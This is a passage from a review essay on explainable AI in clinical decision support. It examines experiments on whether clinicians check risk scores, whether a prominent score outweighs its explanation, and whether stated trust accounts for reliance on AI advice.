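Making an explanation more accurate isn't enough, either. The dermatologists' ratings in the skin experiment suggest that good text can be especially misleading when the diagnosis is wrong. A useful explanation would have to make a wrong output look different from a right one, for instance by listing the findings that count against the diagnosis. In the skin experiment, GPT-4V was asked only for reasons supporting the diagnosis.

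Researchers can test whether clinicians read explanations at all by falsifying the explanation and leaving the output unchanged. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a test, run by the developers of an insulin-dosing system. They shuffled the list of features and contributions in ten cases, so that the reasons no longer made clinical sense, and didn't tell the clinicians. A clinician who is just as willing to accept a dose with nonsensical reasons is probably not using the reasons to check it. Ten cases are too few to settle the question, but a larger trial could use the same method.

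Wrong predictions misled members of the public in the skin experiment even after a tutorial on melanoma, practice questions with feedback, and instructions about the AI and its explanations, so lack of training may not explain their errors. General familiarity with machine learning doesn't seem to help people reject only bad advice either. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with it chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar. But accuracy fell as familiarity rose, which suggests that the most familiar clinicians were rejecting good advice as well as bad.

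They also rated the recommendations as more useful, which is odd because they hardly ever followed them. Jacobs and colleagues recruited through social media over two days and paid each participant with a $20 gift card, so some answers may have been careless. A fairer test of training would show clinicians explanations from a failing model, such as a heat map centred on bone, and then check whether they recognise new examples.

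The objection that online cases are unrealistic applies more to the skin experiment than to Jabbour's. Doctors in the skin experiment saw only a photograph, with no history and no patient to examine. Jabbour's clinicians had the symptoms, laboratory results and X-ray, and got 73% of cases right unaided. They had enough information to challenge a biased prediction but often didn't. On a busy ward, they might be more careful because a real patient could suffer, or less careful because they would have less time.

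But written cases leave out the situation in which checking looks most promising, when a fact about the patient is wrong. In all three experiments those facts were accurate, and the fault lay in the output or the model. Researchers could test a wrong fact, like the reading from the slipped probe, in a simulated ward. They would feed one false reading into a risk model, show half the doctors the score with its list of contributions and the other half the score alone, and record how many in each group checked the probe. The score would have to be a probability, because a wrong probability is harder to recognise than a wrong drug.

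## Whether the prominent score outweighs its explanation

The red 60% suggests to the doctor that her pneumonia patient is in danger, but the list of contributions below it shows that much of that risk comes from an oxygen reading that doesn't fit the patient's appearance. If the doctor reads only the number, even a good explanation won't help her.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a prominent score outweighs its explanation by varying the two separately with clinicians. Researchers usually vary only one of them. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 physicians diagnosed simulated cases with explanations in several formats, including decision trees, highlighted text and flowcharts. The format was associated with how efficiently they worked, but had no detectable effect on their accuracy. *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician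 Prognostic Accuracy* varied how an unexplained prognosis for lung cancer patients was presented, giving it as an absolute figure, relative to a reference point, or both. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, calls for studies that compare a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a statement of its uncertainty, but it doesn't propose varying prominence.

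The nearest evidence is therefore indirect, and some of it comes from eye-tracking.

### Where intensive care doctors looked

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor et al., 2024) recorded the gaze of 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After assessing a patient, the doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A 60-inch television then showed the doses that an AI supposedly recommended, and the doctor could keep or change the prescription.

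The researchers had made up the recommendations, which were safe for four patients and dangerously high or low for the other two. Each came with four explanations: the five most important inputs, the predicted change in short-term mortality, how much better the AI rated the recommended dose than the alternatives, and the three training examples that had most influenced the model.

Doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the extra attention went almost entirely to the recommendation, and that explanations did not appear to "rescue" doctors from bad advice.

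The figures do not fully support the first conclusion. Fixations on the explanations rose by 25%, compared with 37% for the whole screen. If 94 and 75 are averages per explanation, as they seem to be, the four explanations together account for 76 of the 258 additional fixations. The researchers also acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect a difference in attention to the explanations.

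The experiment was also a limited test of whether explanations help doctors check advice. Each patient's explanation was the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so it wasn't designed to expose the dangerous dose. Doctors still seem to have rejected the unsafe vasopressor doses. Their final prescriptions differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and from the safe ones by 0.04. For fluid, the differences were similar, at 155 millilitres an hour for unsafe recommendations and 171 for safe ones. But these differences also depend on how far the doctor's first choice was from the recommendation.

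Unsafe advice probably drew more attention because the doctors had already chosen a dose and the extreme recommendation surprised them. Visual salience doesn't explain the difference, since the television was just as large and bright when the advice was safe. Some physicians have described a similar reaction. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), seven of the 158 participants who left written comments on AI advice said it had made them think harder about the patient or reconsider the case. Five of the seven had received a single recommended treatment rather than options to consider or avoid. One said it felt as though someone were watching and judging the decision.

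### What gaze can and cannot show

If eye-tracking shows that a doctor never looked at an explanation, she can't have used it. Eye-tracking is less informative about doctors who did look. The explanation based on training examples drew the most gaze for its size, about six times what chance would predict, yet doctors rated its usefulness at only 1.4 out of 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. Doctors may have looked at it for longer because it contained more text than the others. Conversely, a doctor could need only a glance to read "oxygen saturation 86%" and realise that it must be wrong.

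The doctors may have looked at the AI screen often, as the fixation counts suggest, without studying it closely. People usually blink less when they concentrate, and the doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's output and explanations, but 12 times a minute while looking at the patient, monitor and chart.

The more important question for the prominence view is whether doctors who looked more also relied more on the advice. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong relationship between the number of fixations and the weight doctors gave the advice. They cite an earlier experiment by Cao and Huang in which people who spent more of their time looking at an AI's recommendation during a spatial reasoning task agreed with it more often. With 19 doctors, the ward experiment could have missed a moderate relationship. But doctors looked most at unsafe advice, and the extra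 attention may have led them to reject it. Making a score more noticeable could therefore increase or reduce reliance on it, depending on whether the doctor has already formed an opinion.

### Adding reasons to a coloured score

In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 doctors, nurses and other staff whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19. CORONET, the tool they studied, gives a score from 0 to 3 on a coloured bar and recommends admission above 1.0. The clinicians saw this prominent score first and got explanations later.

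For the first five patients, clinicians saw the bar, score and recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP chart of the features contributing to the patient's score and a plot comparing the patient with those used to build the model. The plot marked each earlier patient's true outcome, so it showed that some patients with low scores had died.

The researchers included one patient in each half for whom CORONET wrongly recommended discharge. Both needed admission because of their cancer treatment, but the tool accounts only for the severity of COVID-19. Fifteen of the 23 clinicians (65%) followed the wrong advice without an explanation, and 11 (48%) followed it with one.

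That drop matches the checking view's prediction, but it amounts to only four people, and the two wrong scores belonged to different patients. "Daniel" had kidney problems after chemotherapy for lymphoma, while "Christine" had recently had chemotherapy and was at risk from other infections. Every clinician saw Daniel first, without the explanation, and Christine later, with it. Christine's case may have been easier, or the clinicians may have become warier of the tool by then. Wysocki and colleagues could have separated these possibilities from the effect of the explanation by showing half the clinicians Daniel's case with the explanation and Christine's without it.

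The chart wasn't well suited to exposing the mistake either. It listed the features CORONET had used, but the mistake came from something the tool didn't include. To catch it, a clinician had to notice that nothing on the list covered the emergency.

With explanations, clinicians who agreed with the tool decided faster, in a median of 38 seconds instead of 48. Those who disagreed took longer, 84 seconds instead of 61, though this difference could be due to chance. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations reassured clinicians who already agreed and made the others think. The fixed order may also have affected these times, because people get quicker with practice and may lose interest towards the end. Nine of the 23 clinicians spent less than six minutes on all ten patients.

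Clinicians in the study also reported which parts of the display had convinced them to accept or reject a recommendation. Eleven named the coloured score and 15 named the chart of contributing features, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is one of the few direct comparisons of a score with its explanation, but it relies on clinicians' own accounts of what influenced them.

Other studies share the weakness of a fixed order. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians worked first without AI, then with its diagnoses, and then with explanations as well. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) describes a breast cancer experiment that also added information in a set sequence. These designs let each participant serve as their own comparison, but they can't separate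 the effect of the last display from the effect of practice.

### Explanations that staff missed

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, avoided this problem by varying the order. Their 16 participants, mostly ward managers, wore eye-tracking glasses while they considered an AI's suggestions for changing a shift plan, six with explanations and six without. Each explanation was a short line of grey text below the suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

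The study was about staff schedules, not patients' risk. A planner usually works weeks ahead and can correct a mistake, whereas a doctor may have minutes to decide. But the study shows how people divide their attention between advice, its explanation and the information they need to check the advice.

With explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence also barely changed. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that the explanations served as reassurance and partly replaced checking the plan.

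That may be right, but people would have spent some extra time looking at the added text just because they had to read it, and that alone would lower the share of time they spent looking elsewhere. Average time on the plan fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but this change was not reliable. The researchers counted how many suggestions people accepted, but not whether they accepted the good ones. Participants could have made better or worse choices with explanations and still accepted the same number.

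Three participants missed the explanations, although they were taking part in a study of the software. A busy doctor would probably be more likely to miss a line of grey text under a large red number. The visibility of an explanation therefore matters too, and a hospital can increase it. Gaube and colleagues tested arrows placed directly on the X-ray, and the explanations that worked best in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study made the faulty part of a route easy to see. An experiment that compares a large score with a faint explanation would test the effect of visibility more than whether clinicians give more weight to scores or to explanations.

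### Seeing the AI before or after judging

A score can also be prominent because it comes first. A doctor who sees a risk score of 60% before she meets the patient may start from that figure and adjust it, which psychologists call anchoring. If she has already estimated the risk at 20%, she has to revise her own judgment to use the score.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested how the timing of an AI's output affected 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease in the chest. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded a diagnosis first, then saw the output and could revise their answers. The AI gave a percentage for each finding but no explanation, and a red triangle appeared beside any finding at 60% or more.

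When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output first reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. Comparing findings scored at 59% and 60% can test the effect of prominence more directly, because the scores are almost the same but only the second finding has a triangle.

| | Reported at 55–59% (no flag) | Reported at 60–65% (red flag) | Difference |
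|---|---|---|---|
| AI shown first | 20% | 48% | 28 points |
| AI shown after own diagnosis | 25% | 40% | 15 points |

Most of the 15-point difference in the second row probably existed before the radiologists saw the flag, perhaps because findings just above the threshold were easier to see. These radiologists judged first, and they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI. Only 47 of those changes added a finding that the AI had flagged, which is about 4% of the flagged findings. Subtracting the difference that already existed leaves about 13 points as a rough estimate of what the flag added for radiologists who saw it from the start. The researchers' statistical model gives jumps of 24 and 11 points, which also differ by 13.

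This is better evidence for an effect of prominence than a comparison between a pop-up and a line of text, because the red triangle did not interrupt anyone or require a response. But the triangle also meant that the AI judged the finding to be present, so the radiologists may have responded to that judgment rather than to the triangle's colour. A hospital that colours scores above 40% red creates the same ambiguity.

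Seeing the AI's flags first made almost no difference for findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists reported 67% of these when the AI flagged them from the start and 65% when they judged first. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. If people resist anchoring when the stakes are high, a doctor estimating a patient's risk of death may also be less affected by seeing a score first than the overall results suggest.

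Seeing the AI's advice first made radiologists more accurate when it was correct but less accurate when it was wrong. For findings on which experts were most likely to agree, accuracy was 96% with the AI first and 94% with it second when the AI was correct, but 62% with it first and 66% with it second when it was incorrect. Radiologists who made their own judgment first took no longer overall, but they found the AI less useful and rarely changed their minds, even though it was more accurate than they were. Delaying a score may therefore protect doctors from its errors but also lead them to ignore good advice.

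The experiment was small, and earlier studies with the public had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one study in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had made their own judgment before seeing it, and an earlier study of their own that found no anchoring.

If coming first counts as prominence, Xu's skin experiment seems to be the closest anyone has come to comparing the effects of prominence and explanation, because it varied both the order and the type of explanation. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians deferred to the AI particularly strongly when they saw its suggestion first, with a text explanation. That would mean early placement and a fluent explanation strengthen each other rather than compete, but the result depends on only a few doctors.

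### The missing experiment

Researchers could compare the effects of prominence and explanation by extending the simulated ward with the slipped oxygen probe. Each doctor would see a risk score either in small grey type or as a large red banner, with or without a list of contributions. Half the scores would be right and half wrong, making eight conditions. The banner would not require a response, and the list would appear in ordinary black text directly below either version of the score.

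The banner should combine colour and position. In *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a scoping review, one clinician says of red items, "my brain just knows, I keep thinking I need to look at that first". Another expected the red item at the top of a list but found the highest value there instead.

The invented figures below show what the simplest version of each view would predict. Each cell gives the percentage of doctors who follow a correct score, then the percentage who follow an incorrect one.

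| Display | Prominence determines use | Explanations allow checking | Explanations persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small score alone | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| Small score with list | 60 / 40 | 70 / 20 | 75 / 57 |
| Red banner alone | 80 / 63 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| Red banner with list | 80 / 63 | 70 / 20 | 75 / 57 |

Overall accuracy could hide these differences, so the researchers should separate doctors' ability to tell right scores from wrong ones from their general willingness to follow a score. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment with 290 members of the public, used two measures from signal detection theory that could be adapted for this:

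sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Here H would be the share of right scores that doctors follow, and F the share of wrong scores that they follow. Z converts a share into its position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower criterion means doctors follow scores more readily. With the small score alone, sensitivity is 0.5 and the criterion is 0. Under the prominence view, the banner leaves sensitivity at about 0.5 and lowers the criterion to −0.6. Under the persuasion view, the list also leaves sensitivity at 0.5 but lowers the criterion to −0.4. Sensitivity rises only under the checking view, to about 1.4.

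The explanatory list might help less when the score is prominent. For example, it might reduce the share of doctors who follow a wrong score from 40% to 20% when the score is small, but only from 63% to 58% when the score appears in a banner. The prominent score would then have outweighed its explanation, cutting the benefit from 20 percentage points to 5. The list might instead help more with the banner, because a doctor who overlooks a small score will probably overlook the list below it, and the banner might lead her to read both.

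The same study included a group that explored the evidence without getting a recommendation. Similarly, one group of doctors could see the list of facts without the 60%, which would show whether the facts alone prompt them to check the probe. Eye-tracking would identify doctors who never looked at the list. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) shows one practical way to vary such displays. In that study, physicians talked through sepsis cases while a box on the screen showed whichever AI information the researchers had randomly assigned for that patient.

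The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point gap between those two benefits, researchers would need about 1,400 decisions on wrong scores, or roughly 350 doctors who each saw four wrong scores. Detecting a 10-point gap would require nearly 800 doctors. Jabbour's online study recruited 457 clinicians, so a trial with 350 doctors is feasible using written cases, but running it in a simulated ward would be far more expensive.

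## Whether trust accounts for reliance

Many people who recommend explanations assume that an explanation makes clinicians trust a score more, and that this trust makes them rely on it more. The physicians interviewed for *Nothing works without the doctor* described the opposite case, saying that when they could no longer follow the reasons for a system's recommendation, they distanced themselves from it and often went back to their own assessment.

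If trust accounts for reliance, a hospital can judge a display by asking staff how much they trust it. Otherwise, staff could report high trust in a display that doesn't affect their decisions, or say they are wary of one that does.

Suppose doctors rate their trust in the 60% score at 4 out of 10 when it appears alone, and at 7 when it comes with a list of contributions. If each extra point of trust adds 0.05 to the weight of advice, the list should raise the weight by 0.15. A doctor who first put the pneumonia patient's risk at 20% and gave the score alone a weight of 0.30 would give it 0.45 with the list, and so raise the estimate to 38% instead of 32%. To confirm that trust accounts for reliance, researchers have to measure both in the same people and find that both rise when the explanation appears.

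Finding that doctors who trust the score more also rely on it more doesn't show that trust accounts for their reliance. Some doctors may like computers in general, so they rate every system highly and follow its advice. Trust and reliance would then be correlated across doctors even if no explanation could change either.

### How seldom studies measure both

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Only 57 explicitly measured trust, some by more than one method. Of the 57, 41 used self-reports such as questionnaires, 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods, and 17 observed behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI. Six checked whether trust matched the system's performance. Strong and colleagues conclude that this literature can't show how far, or in which direction,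 stated trust and observed reliance differ.

The review treats behaviour as one way of measuring trust, as many researchers do. But if following a score counts as trusting it, the claim that trust leads to reliance is true by definition.

It is also uncertain whether explanations raise stated trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found ten studies of the question, the latest from early 2023. Explanations raised trust in five and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation.

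Some of the positive results are weak. One study asked pathologists whether explanations had increased their trust, and 70% agreed, but it did not measure their trust with and without explanations. Another didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part. In one of the two studies with mixed results, 41 medical practitioners were more inclined to accept chemotherapy recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

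### Two experiments with opposite results

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) measured both trust and reliance in 32 anaesthesia and intensive care doctors in Vienna. Each doctor had four hours to read the records of 59 real, critically ill patients, in a scenario where the pandemic had left intensive care short of beds. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final one.

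Both displays gave the same estimates, which the researchers had based on an existing COVID-19 risk score, but the doctors believed that they came from two independent AI systems. One display added a chart of influential factors that appeared to explain each estimate. Some of the factors were fictional and all the values were random, so the chart couldn't help anyone check an estimate.

The median weight of advice was 0.33 overall, 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, and the difference between the displays was not statistically significant. Months later, the doctors who remembered the two systems rated their trust in the one that explained its advice at a median of 7 out of 10, and their trust in the other at 4. If trust drove reliance, the doctors should have given the explained advice more weight, but they didn't.

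The separate trust ratings are the weakest part of this evidence. The researchers collected them in February 2023, eight to 14 months after the sessions. At the end of the sessions, they had asked only about the software as a whole, and the median rating was 4. The later rating of 7 may reflect a belief that a system that explains itself deserves more trust, rather than how the doctors felt while working.

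Doctors who reported more trust at the end of the session had given the advice more weight (r = 0.56), so trust accounted for about 31% of the variation between doctors in that weight. However, they had just revised 59 estimates, and may have judged how much they trusted the software from how often they had followed it. Their ratings of its influence on their decisions correlated even more strongly with the weight they gave its advice (r = 0.81), which suggests that they knew it was affecting them.

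The doctors also moved further towards some estimates than others, rather than a third of the way each time. In 30% of cases they kept their first answer, and in the rest the median weight was 0.5. A doctor who put the pneumonia patient's risk at 20% would therefore tend either to stay there or to move to about 40%. A general level of trust in a system can't explain why a doctor would accept its advice about one patient and ignore it about the next. Her choice may depend more on how sure she already is, or on whether the advice seems plausible for that patient.

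Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, found the opposite pattern. They analysed answers from 28 healthcare workers recruited online, including 20 nurses and five doctors. Each participant read two patients' histories and estimated each patient's chance of a heart attack in the near future, before and after seeing an AI's prediction.

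The prediction came alone for one patient and with an explanation for the other. The explanation used colour to mark the past diagnoses that most influenced the model and summarised them in text. The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it (p = 0.002). Stated trust did not differ detectably (p = 0.881), nor did participants' confidence in their estimates or their intention to use the system.

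Panigutti and colleagues interpret the higher weight as implicit trust. But if trust is measured by reliance, the result can't show that trust caused the reliance. The explanation may just have summarized the record. A nurse who had overlooked an important diagnosis could see it in blue and raise her own estimate, whatever she thought of the AI.

| | Laxar and colleagues | Panigutti and colleagues |
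|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 anaesthesia and intensive care doctors | 28 healthcare workers, mostly nurses |
| Patients per participant | 59 | 2 |
| Form of the advice | A percentage | A prediction of a heart attack, counted as 100% |
| Content of the explanation | Partly fictional factors with random values | Diagnoses from the patient's record |
| Weight without explanation | 0.35 | 0 |
| Weight with explanation | 0.31 | 0.31 |
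| Stated trust | Higher with explanation, as recalled months later | No detectable difference |

The median weight of explained advice was the same in both experiments. The results differ because the doctors in Vienna used unexplained advice, while at least half of Panigutti's participants ignored it. This may be mainly because the advice took different forms. The doctors in Vienna got a percentage that they could average with their own. Panigutti's participants also had to answer with a percentage, but they saw only a prediction that the patient would have a heart attack. One participant asked for "a numeric assessment of how likely" that was.

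The content of the explanations may also have mattered. Some of the Viennese doctors questioned details of the chart, and Laxar and colleagues suspect that this made them more sceptical of the advice. If so, the doctors were checking the chart to some extent, and its random values may have cancelled out any persuasive effect of having a chart.

Panigutti's result is also less certain than its small p-value suggests. Each participant judged only one patient with each display, and the advice was always correct. The formula also used absolute values, so it counted moving away from the advice as following it.

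### Ten people reading ultrasound images

Some people's trust and reliance may change together even when an average doesn't show it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar in the UK to estimate a fetus's age from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart, so nobody in the study had trained to estimate age by eye.

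Participants estimated fetal age from 65 images, first on their own, then with a model's estimates, and finally with both estimates and explanations. Each explanation matched parts of the image to parts of earlier images from fetuses of known age. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 days when participants saw the model's estimates. It was 14.3 days when they also saw explanations, but this further improvement could easily be due to chance.

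Explanations did not reliably change trust or reliance either. The average weight of advice was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" was 3.3 out of 5 without explanations and 3.0 with them.

The participants gave the advice about twice as much weight as the doctors in Vienna had, although their trust was only a little above the middle of the scale. They probably relied on the model because the task was unfamiliar and they needed help. Panigutti's results offer some support for this explanation, since participants who were less familiar with estimating heart attack risk gave unexplained advice more weight. By the end of the ultrasound study, participants were less comfortable with the idea of using such algorithms in their own practice (3.5 out of 5, down from 4.3), although the model had made them more accurate.

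Individual responses varied widely. When explanations appeared, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. They said that seeing where the model was looking had increased their trust and understanding. Another participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. They said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

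Both cases are consistent with trust driving reliance, but their effects largely cancel out when averaged. A third participant agreed with the model on every image, with or without explanations, and wrote that evidence of its accuracy was all the explanation they needed.

Participants who found the explanations more helpful tended to show a larger drop in error (a correlation of 0.74). But nothing the researchers had asked about beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit. With ten participants, the study could have detected only a very strong predictor. Still, the results give a hospital no way to decide in advance which staff should see explanations.

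### Accepting a diagnosis but ordering a test

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians agreed with an AI more often than with a familiar score, but in some cases trusted the AI less. Each of the 121 participants judged eight patients with sore throats from a description and a smartphone photograph.

For the first four patients, participants saw the Centor score, a well-known rule for estimating the chance of strep throat. For the other four, they saw a simulated AI's diagnosis with one of three kinds of supporting information.

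| Display | Agreed with the advice | Trust (out of 7) | Wanted a strep test for patients without strep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 42% | 4.95 | 30% |
| AI with accuracy figures | 69% | 4.65 | 45% |
| AI with contributing features | 63% | 4.62 | 51% |
| AI with similar cases | 76% | 4.82 | 40% |

Trust was reliably lower with two of the three AI displays, the one showing accuracy figures and the one showing contributing features, than with the Centor score. Agreement was higher with all three AI displays than with the Centor score.

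Much of the difference in agreement may come from the wording of the advice. The AI labeled each case "positive" or "negative", while the Centor score gave a likelihood. For patients who had strep throat, that likelihood was only 11–17%, which the researchers counted as advice to diagnose it. If a clinician saw that range and reasonably decided that the patient probably didn't have strep, the researchers recorded a disagreement. This probably helps explain why clinicians identified only 10% of infections with the Centor score and about 60% with the AI.

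All the clinicians used the Centor score first, and none saw the AI's diagnosis without supporting information. The study therefore can't isolate the effect of explanations on trust or agreement.

The testing figures are more informative, because clinicians wanted reliably more tests with the two displays they trusted less. They accepted the AI's diagnosis more often than the Centor score's, but were less willing to act on it without a check. A doctor could similarly accept that the pneumonia patient's risk is 60%, but repeat the oxygen reading before deciding what to do. Stated trust may therefore better predict whether clinicians verify a score than how far the score changes their estimates. But this pattern comes from group averages, and each clinician judged only two patients without strep under each condition.

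### Following labels despite the outcomes

A clinician who sees what happens to her patients should have a chance to correct misplaced reliance. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, *PLOS Digital Health*, 2026). Each physician decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity.

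After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. It helped in the first experiment and had no effect in the second. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
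| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Gave the drug to "high sensitivity" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "low sensitivity" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 70 | 68 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians in the first experiment also rated the AI's reliability, at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither these ratings nor their general attitudes to AI predicted how often they gave the drug or how much the labels affected their choices. This is evidence against the idea that trust drives reliance, although a single question at the end of the task is a crude measure of trust. Vinas and colleagues suggest that unconscious attitudes might have mattered more, but didn't measure them.

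Following the labels also limited the evidence physicians saw. In the second experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and would have seen about 16 of them recover. In the other group, about 11 patients got the drug and about eight of them recovered. The recovery rates were about the same, but the physician saw about twice as many recoveries in the first group.

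The physician had to compare treated patients with untreated ones to discover that the drug was useless, but only six or seven "high sensitivity" patients went untreated. Physicians who gave the drug more often also rated it as more effective, which fits this account but doesn't prove it.

A risk score could have a similar effect on a ward. If doctors send only high-scoring patients to intensive care, they rarely learn how low-scoring patients would have done there. They could keep relying on a poor score, even one they never trusted much, because their own decisions prevent them from seeing its mistakes.

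It was reasonable for the physicians to follow the labels at first, because they knew nothing else about the patients and nobody had told them the AI was untested. Most doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to.

By the end, participants had seen 60 outcomes that should have made them doubt the labels. But nobody did the task without labels, so the experiments can't show how much of the belief in the useless drug was due to the AI. Earlier research has found that people often overrate useless treatments when most patients recover anyway.

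### Showing accuracy on similar past cases

A hospital therefore can't learn from a trust questionnaire whether a display changes decisions, let alone improves them. A more direct approach is to tell clinicians how often the system is right. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of doing this.

Participants made better decisions when they were told how the system had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when the AI was confident but wrong. Telling them the system's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. The article is about physicians, but its abstract doesn't say that the 272 participants were clinicians, so the result may not apply to clinicians.

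An invented example shows why information about similar cases could help. Suppose a system is right about 72 of 80 patients with typical symptoms but only eight of 20 with unusual ones, or 80 of 100 overall. A doctor working alone is right 65% of the time in both groups. If she knows only the overall figure, her best policy is to follow the system every time, which gives 80 correct decisions. If she knows its accuracy in each group, she can follow it for typical patients and use her own judgement for the others, which gives 85 correct decisions (72 + 13).

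Participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system better. Gurney and colleagues take this to suggest that "calibration develops through exposure rather than explanation". But a summary of past performance is on-screen information that a person can use on the first case. Decisions that improved with practice would be evidence for exposure. The physicians who gave the invented drug had plenty of exposure and still didn't learn that the labels were wrong.

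The 272 participants may have understood more or less than they reported, as people did in the experiment with cancer risk explanations. The result still makes sense, because people can know when to doubt a model without knowing how it works.

A hospital would need enough similar patients with known outcomes to tell doctors how often the model had been right for them. If it had been right in 12 of 20 similar cases, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. This information could also mislead the doctor whose patient has the slipped oxygen probe. The software would look for earlier patients with a saturation of 86%, most of whom really had low oxygen. If the model had been accurate for them, its record would reassure the doctor about a score that is wrong for her patient. A list of the inputs that contributed to the score would at least show her the oxygen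 reading.

*Do as AI say* proposes training clinicians with a library of test cases selected to show a system's strengths and weaknesses. This would give them the exposure Gurney and colleagues have in mind, without their own treatment decisions determining which mistakes they see. The library could include patients with faulty readings, so that doctors learn to check the probe before they need to on a ward.

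## Whether a changed risk estimate changes treatment

A doctor who has learned when to rely on the 60% score still has to decide how to treat the woman with pneumonia. A score usually affects care in three steps: the doctor notices it, revises her own estimate, and orders something she would not otherwise have ordered. Experiments that report a weight of advice measure the second step, but a large change in the doctor's estimate can produce little or no change in what she orders.

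A display can also change what clinicians do without changing their risk estimates. For example, the Vanderbilt pop-up may have led some neurologists to ask about suicide even though their opinion of the patient's risk stayed the same.

### Estimates and thresholds

Suppose the doctor moves patients to intensive care when she puts their risk of death above 50%. She first puts the woman's risk at 20%, then sees the score of 60% and raises her estimate to 32%. The woman stays on the ward, as she would have without the score. To reach 50%, the doctor would have had to give the score a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.3. If she had first put another patient's risk at 48% and he had the same score, a weight of 0.3 would raise her estimate to 51.6% and she would move him. With this score, a weight of 0.3 therefore changes her decision only for patients whose risk she first put close to the threshold.

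The best place for the threshold depends on what is at stake. Let B be the benefit of acting for a patient who needs it, and H the harm of acting for one who doesn't. If p is the probability that the patient needs it, acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which gives:

threshold = H / (H + B)

If a needed referral does as much good as an unneeded one does harm, the threshold for referring is a 50% risk. The British threshold of 3% for suspected cancer implies that the good is about 32 times the harm. A doctor who lowers her estimate from 40% to 10% would therefore still be right to refer.

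Few doctors are likely to work this out for each patient. In *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) draw on a theory that people decide mainly from the rough meaning of a number, such as "low" or "high", and from simple values, such as a belief that missing a cancer is the worst possible mistake. If 20% and 32% both mean "worrying" to a doctor, she has no reason to change her plan.

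### Better prognoses, the same referrals

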